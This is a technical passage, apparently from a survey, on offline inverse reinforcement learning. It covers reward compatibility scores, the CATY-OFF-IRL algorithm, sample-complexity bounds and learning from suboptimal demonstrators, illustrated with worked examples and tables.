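2. When a user proposes a reward, it averages that reward over the expert's trajectories to estimate the expert's return, and plans with the exploration data to estimate the optimal return. The difference is the estimated score.

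If each of the two estimates is within $\epsilon/2$, the score is within $\epsilon$. Without logarithmic factors, the following numbers suffice:

| Environment | Rewards to score | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | One | $\dfrac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\dfrac1\delta$ | $\dfrac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\dfrac1\delta$ |
| Tabular | All | $\dfrac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\dfrac1\delta$ | $\dfrac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(S+\log\dfrac1\delta\right)$ |
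| Linear MDP | All linear ones | $\dfrac{H^3d}{\epsilon^2}\log\dfrac1\delta$ | $\dfrac{H^5d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d+\log\dfrac1\delta\right)$ |

The last row doesn't contain $S$ because, under a linear reward, the expert's return depends only on the average features of its actions at each stage. These averages are $Hd$ numbers in total, so the learner doesn't need to know what the expert does in each state.

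Lazzati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of exploration episodes that matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors in both tabular cases. They have no lower bound for linear MDPs. Neither paper includes experiments.

### Best and worst non-compatibility

In the offline setting, the learner can estimate the expert's return from the expert's trajectories. The optimal return is harder to estimate because it depends on the outcomes of actions missing from the data.

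In the two-action example, the reward that gives 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ and 0 in $s_1$ has a score of $q$, and the expert's trajectories contain no information about $q$. Any number the learner returns is therefore wrong by at least $1/2$ for at least one of $q=0$ and $q=1$. Lazzati and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can learn the score from such data, however many trajectories it is given.

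They replace the score with its smallest and largest values over $[p]$, the transition models that agree with $p$ on the triples the behaviour policy covers:

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}^{\text{best}}(r)=\min_{p'\in[p]}\bigl(J^*(p',r)-J(\pi^E;p',r)\bigr),$$

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}^{\text{worst}}(r)=\max_{p'\in[p]}\bigl(J^*(p',r)-J(\pi^E;p',r)\bigr).$$

As long as the behaviour policy covers the expert's actions, only the optimal return varies across $[p]$, and the learner can minimise or maximise it separately.

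Here are the scores in the two-action example for the five rewards from the comparison of the inner and outer sets, with only the expert's data:

| Reward | Best | Worst | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in $s_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ | 0 | 1 | $q$ |
| 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start, 1 in $s_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | $\max(0,\,0.5-q)$ |
| 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start, $-1$ in $s_0$ at stage 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
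| 1 for $a_2$ at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first reward has a worst score of 0, and only the first reward is in the inner set. The first four have a best score of 0, and these are the ones in the outer set. This holds in general. If the worst score is 0, the expert is optimal under every model in $[p]$, and if the best score is 0, the expert is optimal under at least one. Therefore

$$\{r:\overline{\mathcal{C}}^{\text{worst}}(r)=0\}\ \subseteq\ \mathcal{R}_p\ \subseteq\ \{r:\overline{\mathcal{C}}^{\text{best}}(r)=0\}.$$

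*Reward Compatibility* states this inclusion backwards. This is a slip, since the same section later correctly calls the set of rewards with zero worst score sub-feasible.

Given a threshold $\Delta$, a reward is acceptable wherever the unseen actions lead if its worst score is at most $\Delta$, and unacceptable wherever they lead if its best score is above $\Delta$. Otherwise, the data don't determine whether it is acceptable.

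A positive threshold makes expert-only data more useful. With only the courier's own log, the reward for useful deliveries has a worst score of 0.2, because she earns 0.8 and the back road could earn her 1. The reward is not in the inner set, but a user with $\Delta=0.3$ can accept it without any data on the back road.

That user can even accept a version with a worst score of 0.25 that adds 0.05 for taking the back road. With expert-only data, no reward in the inner set can favour an alternative like this. A positive $\Delta$ avoids this limit, which Lazzati and colleagues call a "bitter lesson", but the user then accepts rewards under which the courier may forgo up to 0.3.

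### CATY-OFF-IRL, step by step

CATY-OFF-IRL is the offline version of the algorithm, for tabular environments. For a proposed reward $r$, it does the following:

1. It estimates the expert's return as the average of $r$ over the expert's trajectories.
2. It lists the triples that occur in the behaviour data and estimates their transition probabilities by the observed frequencies.
3. It runs extended value iteration twice, sending every unobserved action to the best possible next state in one run and to the worst in the other. This gives an upper and a lower estimate of the optimal return.
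4. It subtracts the expert's estimated return from both. The lower difference is the estimated best score, and the upper difference is the estimated worst score.
5. It compares each score with the threshold and returns two yes-or-no answers.

IRLO also uses extended value iteration, but forces the agent to take the expert's action in every state the expert visits. CATY-OFF-IRL lets the agent choose the best action everywhere, so it doesn't require the expert's action in any given state. The expert's policy can therefore be random, and mistakes do less harm. If the courier mistakenly takes the back road on one of 207 trips, IRLO could give a wrong result, but the courier's estimated return under the reward for useful deliveries falls by only about 0.0015.

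The two returns come from different datasets, so even a perfectly fitting reward rarely has an estimated score of exactly 0. Suppose the motorway's success rate in the coin-tossing colleague's log is again 80%, so the optimal return is 0.8 in both runs. Both scores are 0.02 if 78% of the courier's own trips reached the ring road, and $-0.02$ if 82% did. A threshold of 0 would reject the reward in the 78% case, although its true score is 0.

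### How many trajectories CATY-OFF-IRL needs

Theorem 6.3 gives the number of trajectories that suffice for both scores to be within $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes a single starting state. As before, $\rho_b$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any triple it covers, and $Z_b$ is the number of these triples. For one reward,

$$\tau^E\le\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\right),\qquad \tau^b\le\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^5\ln^2\frac{Z_b}{\delta}}{\epsilon^2\rho_b}+\frac{H\ln\frac1\delta}{\ln\frac1{1-\rho_b}}\right),$$

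and for all rewards at once,

$$\tau^E\le\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\right),\qquad \tau^b\le\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^4\ln\frac{Z_b}{\delta}}{\epsilon^2\rho_b}\left(S+\ln\frac{Z_b}{\delta}\right)+\frac{\ln\frac1\delta}{\ln\frac1{1-\rho_b}}\right).$$

The same bounds hold for an expert whose suboptimality lies in a known range. The last term in each bound on $\tau^b$ ensures that every covered triple appears in the data. The paper's theorem omits the factor $H$ from this term for one reward, but Lemma 6.5 includes it. The omission doesn't change the order of the bound, because the first term is larger for any useful $\epsilon$.

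The first term comes from the error in the optimal return:

1. Once the data contain every covered triple, the true and estimated problems leave the same triples open. The proof can therefore fill these in with the same transition probabilities in both problems, and compare the resulting optimal returns.
2. For any policy, the difference in return is at most the sum, over the covered triples the policy visits, of the error in the expected value of the next state.
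3. After $n$ visits to a triple, that error is of order $H/\sqrt n$, and $n$ is roughly $\tau^b\rho_b$ for the rarest triple. Over $H$ stages, the total is of order $H^2/\sqrt{\tau^b\rho_b}$.
4. Setting this to $\epsilon/2$ and solving for $\tau^b$ gives $H^4/(\epsilon^2\rho_b)$.

As with the feasible set, covering all rewards at once adds a factor containing $S$. For one reward, the algorithm avoids this factor by randomly splitting the behaviour data into $H$ parts and using each part for only one stage. The estimates for one stage are then independent of the values at later stages, so only an average has to be accurate. But each stage has only $1/H$ of the data, so $H^4$ becomes $H^5$.

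This trade is not always worthwhile. The values used earlier for IRLO and PIRLO were $S=10$, $A=4$, $H=10$, $\epsilon=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\rho_b=0.01$. Without constants and hidden logarithms, and with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(Z_b/\delta)$, the first term is about 212 million behaviour trajectories with splitting, which covers one reward, and 67 million without splitting, which covers all of them. With the other values fixed, splitting the data lowers the bound only if there are more than about 40 states. With fewer, a user with a single reward would do better not to split the data.

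The number of expert trajectories does fall sharply, from about 184,000 for all rewards to 460 for one.

### When the behaviour data miss the expert's actions

In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues assumed that the behaviour policy covers the expert's actions. Theorem 6.3 omits this assumption, and the 2025 paper presents that as an advantage of the score. But without the assumption, the proof is about slightly different quantities from those the paper defines.

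The definitions of the best and worst scores subtract the expert's return under the same model $p'$ that determines the optimal return. The algorithm and the proof of Theorem 6.3 instead subtract the expert's return under the true model $p$, which the expert's trajectories reveal. These two returns are guaranteed to be equal if the behaviour data cover the expert's actions, but otherwise they may differ.

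Suppose the reward is again the one for useful deliveries, and the courier's colleague always takes the back road and then delivers. The colleague's log has no data on the motorway, and CATY-OFF-IRL doesn't use the courier's own log to estimate transitions.

- By the definition, the worst case is that the motorway always leads to the queue. The courier then earns 0 and could have earned 0.5 on the back road, so the worst score is 0.5. The best score is 0, because the motorway might always lead to the ring road.
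- With unlimited data, the algorithm finds that the courier earns 0.8 and that the optimal return is between 0.5 and 1. It returns a worst score of 0.2 and a best score of $-0.3$.

More data cannot remove this gap, so Theorem 6.3 is false for the scores as the paper defines them unless the behaviour data cover the expert. The theorem holds for the quantities that the algorithm estimates. These are still useful because the true optimal return always lies between the two extremes, so the true score, here 0, lies between $-0.3$ and 0.2. A user can apply the thresholds as before, but rewards in the outer set need not have a best score of exactly 0.

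The simplest remedy is to estimate the transitions from both datasets together. The combined data always cover the expert's actions, so the two versions of the scores agree. Lazzati and colleagues mention that pooling may improve results in practice, but they keep the datasets separate to simplify the analysis. Theorem 6.3 therefore doesn't apply directly to the pooled version.

### No offline guarantee for large state spaces

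CATY-OFF-IRL does not extend to linear MDPs, although the score was originally introduced to handle large state spaces. The best and worst scores treat each triple as either covered or not. In a continuous state space, a dataset will miss almost every triple, and the set $[p]$ then allows nearly any transition. The set also includes nonlinear models, so it ignores the information in the features about unseen states. Even with finitely many states, the factor $1/\rho_b$ makes the bound grow with the number of covered state-action pairs.

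Lazzati and colleagues therefore leave offline linear MDPs to future work, and suggest basing a new score on existing offline RL measures of coverage for these MDPs. No such extension seems to have appeared as of October 2026. The nearest later work is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which trains parametrised reward and value functions on fixed datasets from several demonstrators. The method can handle large state spaces in practice, but the convergence of its training procedure is outside the paper's scope.

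## Changing the assumption about the demonstrator

A low score means only that the expert did well under a reward, so many rewards still score low. We can also reduce this ambiguity by assuming more about how the demonstrator chooses. If the learner knows how much return the courier gives up, or how her mistakes arise, it can rule out more rewards from the same log. But the extra information comes from the assumption, not the data, so a false assumption can rule out the true reward.

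### A known range for the expert's loss

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) also consider an expert that is not optimal, but whose loss under its true reward lies in a known range from $L$ to $U$. The loss is the return the expert forgoes, $\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)$, so the feasible set becomes

$$\mathcal{R}^{L,U}=\left\{r : L\le\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)\le U\right\}.$$

The corresponding score is the distance from the loss to the range:

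$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}^{L,U}(r)=\min_{x\in[L,U]}\left|\,\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)-x\,\right|.$$

Here are the scores of the five rewards from the two-action example, for a learner given $q=0.3$. A reward fits if its score is 0.

| Reward | Expert's loss | Score for $[0,0]$ | Score for $[0,0.25]$ | Score for $[0.25,0.5]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in $s_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
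| 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start, 1 in $s_1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 for $a_2$ at the start, $-1$ in $s_0$ at stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 for $a_2$ at the start | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Raising $U$ from 0 to 0.25 adds rewards to the set and removes none. A user would get the same set by assuming an optimal expert and accepting scores up to $\Delta=0.25$, although $\Delta$ is the user's tolerance and $U$ is a claim about the expert.

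The range $[0.25,0.5]$, where $L$ is positive, excludes the only reward in the table under which the expert is optimal and allows two under which $a_1$ is a mistake. It also excludes the reward that is 0 everywhere, which fits every optimal expert.

In the offline setting, the loss can be anything between the best and the worst non-compatibility, which we write as $m$ and $M$. The best and worst scores for the range are then

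$$\max(0,\;L-M,\;m-U)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max(0,\;L-m,\;M-U).$$

With only the expert's trajectories, the reward that is 1 in $s_0$ and $s_2$ has $m=0$ and $M=1$. For the range $[0.25,0.5]$, its scores are 0 and 0.5, so the data don't determine whether this reward fits. The reward that is 1 in $s_1$ has $m=M=0$, so both of its scores are 0.25 and the learner can exclude it without seeing $a_2$. CATY-OFF-IRL already computes both extremes, so its sample bounds are the same as for an optimal expert.

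Lazzati and colleagues also extend their impossibility result for large state spaces to these sets, but the extension is weaker than the original. Their proof reuses the one-step environment, where the learner must distinguish between two feasible sets. These sets were a distance of 1 apart for an optimal expert, but for the range $[0,0.1]$ and a million equally likely starting states, the distance is only $U/(S-1)$, or about $10^{-7}$. Their proof that the learner must query every state therefore works only if the learner needs an accuracy finer than that.

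If the range is wrong, the true reward may be missing from the set. Suppose the expert in the table is optimal and its true reward is 1 in $s_1$. Assuming a loss between 0.25 and 0.5 excludes this reward, and the expert is suboptimal under every reward left in the set. Setting $L$ too low or $U$ too high is safer, because it only adds rewards to the set.

### Imperfect experts alongside an optimal one

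A racing team that wants to know what its professional drivers are aiming for may also have data from test drivers and trainees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that data from imperfect experts like these can shrink the feasible set. The learner observes one optimal expert and several imperfect ones. For each imperfect expert $i$, it knows a bound $\xi_i$ on how much less that expert earns than the optimal one, starting from any state.

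Suppose the courier is optimal and has a colleague who always takes the back road and then delivers. The employer knows that the colleague earns at most 0.35 less than she does. Under the reward for useful deliveries, she earns 0.8 and he earns 0.5, so this reward still fits. Under the reward of 1 for taking the motorway, he earns 1 less than she does, so the employer can now discard it.

Poiani and colleagues make this precise for an infinite horizon with discount factor $\gamma$. Metelli and colleagues had shown in 2021 that every reward under which an expert is optimal everywhere has the form

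$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a).$$

Here $V$ is a value function, and $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$ is how much worse action $a$ is than the expert's own action, for which it is 0. Each imperfect expert adds one linear constraint on $\zeta$ for every starting state $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\zeta(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]\le\xi_i .$$

The left-hand side is the total return that expert $i$ loses by deviating from the optimal expert. The constraint therefore only affects actions that expert $i$ takes and the optimal expert does not. An imperfect expert is most informative when it behaves very differently from the optimal one but loses little return. It adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal expert. An expert with a bound of $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more also adds no information, because no policy can lose more than that when rewards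 lie between 0 and 1.

This extra information does not make the set easier to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem needs at least as many samples as with a single expert, and sometimes more. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the smallest probability with which the imperfect experts play their actions, and let $q=\max_i\xi_i/\pi_{\min}$. If $q\le1$, uniform sampling needs a number of samples of order

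$$\max\left\{\frac{q^2S\log\frac1\delta}{\pi_{\min}\,\epsilon^2},\ \frac{SA\left(S+\log\frac1\delta\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound. The second term is the cost of a single optimal expert. The first comes from estimating how often an imperfect expert takes its rare actions. All of this assumes a simulator that also returns an action from every expert in any state, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a fixed dataset.

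As with non-compatibility, the scale of the reward matters. The employer discarded the reward of 1 for taking the motorway, but a reward of 0.3 for taking it leads to the same decisions and is still allowed, because the colleague then loses only 0.3, which is within the limit of 0.35. The limit is informative only if the employer also knows what a typical delivery is worth in the same units.

### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

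*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026) drops the assumption that the expert is optimal. It has $K$ demonstrators, each with a declared upper bound $\epsilon^k$ on its loss, and a reward fits if no demonstrator's loss under that reward exceeds its bound. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which fixes their scale.

A linear program can represent the resulting set. Let $d^k(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each pair, so that its normalised return is $\sum_{s,a}d^k(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. A reward $r$ fits exactly when there are numbers $v(s)$ such that

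$$v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\qquad\text{for all }s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)-\sum_{s,a}d^k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ \le\ \epsilon^k\qquad\text{for all }k,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the starting distribution. The first line makes $(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)v(s)$ an upper bound on the best possible return, and the smallest $v$ that satisfies it attains that return. The second line then compares this return with what each demonstrator earned. Everything is linear in $r$ and $v$, and one $v$ serves all demonstrators, so each new demonstrator adds only one constraint.

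A new constraint can never enlarge the set. It removes at least one reward exactly when the new demonstrator's declared loss is smaller than its largest loss under any reward still in the set. A simple sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon'<\frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{Z}|},$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and $\alpha$ is the share of time that the new one spends elsewhere. To see why, consider the reward that pays $1/|\mathcal{Z}|$ on every pair in $\mathcal{Z}$ and 0 elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one loses $\alpha/|\mathcal{Z}|$. With 20 visited pairs and a newcomer that spends 40% of its time elsewhere, a declared loss below 0.02 is enough.

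The paper measures recovery by the *gap*, the largest loss that any accepted reward assigns to the truly optimal policy. It gives two upper bounds on the gap, and both assume that the declared losses don't exclude any target reward.

- If some mixture of the demonstrators has nearly the same visit frequencies $d^\star$ as the optimal policy, the gap is at most $\lVert d-d^\star\rVert_1+\epsilon$, where $d$ and $\epsilon$ are the mixture's visit frequencies and declared loss.
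- No demonstrator needs to be near-optimal if the demonstrators together expose every bad reward. For each reward $\tilde r$ that costs the optimal policy more than $\delta$, there must be a correct reward $r'$ under which some demonstrator's loss is within $\delta$ of its declared limit. Moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than that demonstrator's. The demonstrator then exceeds its limit under $\tilde r$, so the gap is at most $\delta$.

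The second condition, which the paper calls sufficient coverage, requires more than having someone demonstrate each correct action. Suppose drivers start each day at a northern or a southern depot with equal probability, and each depot has a correct road and a wrong road. Anna takes the correct road only in the north, and Ben only in the south. The true reward is 0.5 for taking the correct road at either depot, so each driver's expected reward falls 0.25 short of the optimum. Under the reverse reward, which gives 0.5 for each wrong road, each driver also falls 0.25 short. The reverse reward therefore fits the demonstrations equally well, although the truly optimal policy falls 0.5 short under it.

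Carla always takes the right road in the north and takes it 60% of the time in the south. She loses 0.1 under the true reward and 0.4 under the reverse one, so her data, with a declared loss of 0.1, rule out the reverse reward. They don't rule out a milder version that gives 0.3 for each wrong road and 0.2 for each right one. Under that reward, Carla loses 0.08 and Anna and Ben lose 0.05 each. The best policy under it is still to take the wrong road everywhere.

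The same thing happens in general. Mixing any reward with a constant reward reduces every demonstrator's loss proportionally without changing which policy is best. So if every declared loss is positive, any reward fits once it is mixed with enough of a constant reward. The gap can then be small, but it cannot be 0 unless the supposedly optimal policy is optimal under every reward. The "exact recovery" in the paper's conclusion therefore requires at least one optimal demonstrator, with a declared loss of 0.

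The set is also never empty, because it always contains a constant reward. If someone declares Carla's loss as 0.02, the set excludes the true reward, but the linear program still has a solution and gives no warning. When nobody knows the losses, the paper suggests treating them as tuning parameters, starting with large values and lowering them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

For fixed datasets and large state spaces, the paper replaces the program with a loss function for two parametrised functions, one for the reward and one for $v$. The loss function has three parts:

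1. The first rewards a large difference in return between the average demonstrator and a deliberately poor baseline policy. This selects one reward from the set and steers away from constant ones.
2. The second penalises a demonstrator's loss when it exceeds the declared bound.
3. The third penalises violations of the inequality for $v$, but only at state-action pairs in the data.

Because of the third part, this version only loosely constrains the rewards of unseen actions. If the courier's log is the only data, a reward of 1 for taking the back road and 0 for everything else violates no constraint, because the log contains no transition from that road. Even the super-feasible set excludes this reward. The first part gives the learner no reason to choose it, but doesn't rule it out. One remedy, used in the tabular version of the method, is to require the inequality to hold with a fixed margin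 at every pair that no demonstrator visited.

### Choice probabilities that reveal advantages

Declared losses limit how badly a demonstrator does overall. A model of noisy choice instead specifies how often it makes each mistake. Under the maximum-entropy or *logit* model, the demonstrator takes action $a$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_h(s,a))$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it takes the better action. The values are those of an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness:

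$$V_h(s)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_a\exp\bigl(\beta Q_h(s,a)\bigr),\qquad Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

By the first equation, the exponentials add up to $\exp(\beta V_h(s))$. The probability of an action is therefore $\exp(\beta Q_h(s,a)-\beta V_h(s))$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\frac1\beta\log\pi_h(a|s)=Q_h(s,a)-V_h(s)=A_h(s,a).$$

Action probabilities thus reveal how much worse each inferior action is. An optimal expert's behaviour shows only that the other actions are no better. Substituting the equation for $Q_h$ gives the reward itself:

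$$r_h(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi_h(a|s)+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s').$$

This holds for any choice of $V$ with $V_{H+1}=0$. So even a learner that knows the policy and the transitions exactly is left with one free number for every state and stage, as well as the scale $\beta$, and needs a normalisation to fix them.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the courier delivers on 73% of her visits to the ring road, 62% of those to the village and 50% of those to the queue. The log odds of delivering are 1, 0.5 and 0, so these are the rewards for delivering minus the rewards for resting. If the employer knows that resting is worth 0 everywhere, these numbers are the rewards for delivering.

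The normalisation also fixes the values needed for the first stage, which are about 1.31 for the ring road, 0.97 for the village and 0.69 for the queue. The motorway leads to an average value of 1.19 and the back road to 0.97, so a courier who cares only about deliveries should take the motorway on about 55% of days. If the log shows a much higher share, the courier must like the motorway for some other reason.

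Without the normalisation, the employer could add 1 to both rewards at the ring road and subtract 0.8 from the reward for taking the motorway. The new reward predicts the same behaviour, because the motorway leads to the ring road with probability 0.8. But if roadworks lower that probability to 0.4, the original reward predicts the motorway on 49% of days and the new one on 39%. Dynamic discrete choice, the econometric version of this model, needs the same kind of normalisation.

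The logit model also makes expert-only data more useful. A demonstrator with a finite $\beta$ takes every action some of the time, so enough of its own trajectories will cover everything it can reach. However, estimating the probabilities of rare actions accurately takes many visits. After 400 visits to the depot, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.17 for a road that the courier takes 10% of the time and about 0.5 for one she takes 1% of the time. If she never took a road, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity, and the learner needs a further assumption.

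### Maximum likelihood on a fixed dataset

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, fit the logit model to offline data. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, has two stages:

1. It estimates the transition model from recorded transitions and computes a penalty $u(s,a)$ that is larger where the estimate is less certain. In practice, the penalty comes from an ensemble of estimated models.
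2. It looks for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. To predict those actions, it plans in the estimated model, with the penalty subtracted from the reward.

The algorithm alternates between one update of the reward and one improvement of the policy, because solving a full planning problem for every candidate reward would be slow. Zeng and colleagues prove that it converges to an approximate stationary point. If the reward is linear in its parameters and the data cover the expert's actions well enough, the algorithm finds approximately the best estimate.

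Their statistical guarantee is for finite state and action spaces. Let $\Omega$ be the set of state-action pairs that the expert visits and $\mathcal{S}^E$ the set of states it visits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the log-likelihood of the learned reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable one if the data contain enough transitions for every pair in $\Omega$. Their total number must be at least of order

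$$\frac{\gamma^2\,|\Omega|\,|\mathcal{S}^E|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta},$$

leaving out constants that depend on the size of the reward and on $\delta$.

The data don't have to cover actions that the expert avoids. This is consistent with the two-action example because the guarantee is about likelihood, not distance to the true reward. The learned reward and the best one both predict behaviour using the same estimated transitions and penalties, so if the estimate is wrong about where the back road goes, the error affects both predictions.

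The penalty can even replace the reward as an explanation of the expert's behaviour. Suppose the courier's log has no trips on the back road, so that road has a penalty of 5 and the motorway has a penalty of 0. If the roads are otherwise equally good, a constant reward is enough to predict that she takes the motorway 99.3% of the time. This explanation is reasonable if she avoids the back road because she doesn't know it, but if she knows it well and dislikes it, the learned reward won't reflect that dislike.

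Zeng and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier offline IRL and imitation methods by a large margin in simulated robot control tasks, especially when there were few expert demonstrations. Yue and colleagues' CLARE (2023) applies a similar caution to the reward itself. It combines expert data with more varied, lower-quality data and an estimated transition model.

### Mistakes that are not random

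The logit model assumes that worse actions are less likely and that the demonstrator's level of care, $\beta$, is the same everywhere. Suppose the courier is half as careful at stage 2 as at stage 1. This halves her log-odds at stage 2, so a learner that assumes a constant $\beta$ will undervalue deliveries relative to roads by a factor of two.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that systematic mistakes can reverse the conclusion, using a one-step problem in which $a_1$ is the right action. Suppose one demonstrator plays $a_1$ 99% of the time and three others always play $a_2$. With $\beta=1$ for everyone, the maximum-likelihood reward gives 1 to $a_2$ and 0 to $a_1$, because $a_2$ is about three times as common in the data. Assigning a smaller $\beta$ to the bad demonstrators doesn't solve the problem, because enough of them will still outweigh the good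 one. If the declared losses are 0.01 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, every reward in the feasible set gives $a_2$ at most about 0.01 more than $a_1$.

The paper constructs a similar failure for methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations. All the rankings are correct, but a bad action is ranked below a mediocre one more often than below the best one. The ranking-based estimate then gives the highest reward to the mediocre action.

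The declared-loss method did better in both of the paper's experiments, where the demonstrator makes systematic mistakes. The first uses a $20\times20$ grid with 20 portals, and the demonstrator walks past any portal it doesn't know about. The numbers below are the truly optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 demonstrators |
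|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared losses | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Declared losses | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first case, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and is therefore optimal. In the second case, no demonstrator knows every portal, and maximum entropy hardly improved with more data. But unlike Anna and Ben, these demonstrators differ only in which portals they know. They all take the best route they know to the same goal.

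The second experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The test measured how often the learned model preferred the optimal response to one with at most one wrong call. With declared losses, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would achieve.

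## Which rewards each approach accepts as correct

Imperfect demonstrators change which rewards fit, but even when the expert is optimal, approaches to offline IRL use different criteria for whether an inferred reward is correct. Applying each criterion to the same six rewards shows where the approaches differ.

### Six rewards in the two-action example

In the two-action example with $q=0.6$, the expert's $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$, and $a_2$ would lead to $s_2$ 60% of the time. No episode can be in $s_1$ or $s_2$ at stage 1, and the example doesn't specify what the actions do there. We assume both actions have the same effect, which matters only for the definition of optimal everywhere.

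All entries that the following list doesn't mention are 0.

- The *zero* reward gives 0 for everything.
- The *imitation* reward gives $-1$ for $a_2$ in every state at both stages.
- The *delayed* reward gives 0.5 for $a_2$ in $s_0$ at stage 1, and 1 for $a_1$ in $s_1$ at stage 2.
- The *near miss* gives 0.05 in $s_2$ at stage 2, for either action.
- The *large miss* gives 1 in $s_2$ at stage 2, for either action.
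- The *unvisited* reward gives $-0.5$ for $a_1$ in $s_2$ at stage 2.

The scores in the table are non-compatibilities. The true score and the two columns on optimality use the actual transition probabilities. The other columns assume the learner has only the expert's trajectories. An entry in the last column is "accept" if the worst score is at most $\Delta=0.05$, and "undecided" if only the best score is.

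| Reward | True score | Best score | Worst score | Optimal everywhere | Optimal from the start | Inner set | Outer set | $\Delta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| Delayed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes | no | yes | undecided |
| Near miss | 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | no | no | no | yes | accept |
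| Large miss | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | no | no | no | yes | undecided |
| Unvisited | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes | accept |

Under the delayed reward, the expert earns 1. Playing $a_2$ would earn 0.5 immediately and another 1 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.9, so the expert is right to wait. But $a_2$ would earn 1.5 if it always led to $s_1$, which is also consistent with the expert's log. Under the large miss, the expert earns nothing and $a_2$ would earn 0.6 on average, though any average from 0 to 1 is consistent with the log.

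A larger log would not change any entry, so the disagreements come from the definitions.

### Do unvisited states matter?

The two definitions of optimality differ only on the unvisited reward. Under this reward, $a_1$ is suboptimal in $s_2$. The expert would play $a_1$ in that state but never reaches it.

Zhao and colleagues use the stricter definition, optimal everywhere. They acknowledge that it is stronger than the standard one, but say that it is common in the IRL literature. Their reward mapping relies on it. For a deterministic expert, the mapping is the finite-horizon version of the formula that Metelli and colleagues gave in 2021:

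$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{a\ne\pi_h^E(s)\}.$$

The user chooses any value function $V$, with $V_{H+1}=0$, and any $A\ge0$. $A_h(s,a)$ is how much worse $a$ is than the expert's action, so it has the opposite sign to the usual advantage. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if $a$ is not the expert's action and 0 if it is.

The delayed reward results from setting $V$ to 1 for $s_0$ at stage 1 and for $s_1$ at stage 2, and setting $A$ to 0.1 for $a_2$ at the start and to 1 for $a_2$ in $s_1$ at stage 2. The entry for $a_2$ at the start is then $1-0.4-0.1=0.5$, as required.

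No choice of $V$ and $A$ gives the unvisited reward. Its entry of $-0.5$ for $a_1$ in $s_2$ requires $V_2(s_2)=-0.5$, so $a_2$ would have to get $-0.5$ or less, but it gets 0. In general, the mapping generates every reward between $-1$ and 1 under which the expert is optimal everywhere, and it generates no reward under which the expert is not. Its results for the six rewards are therefore those in the "optimal everywhere" column.

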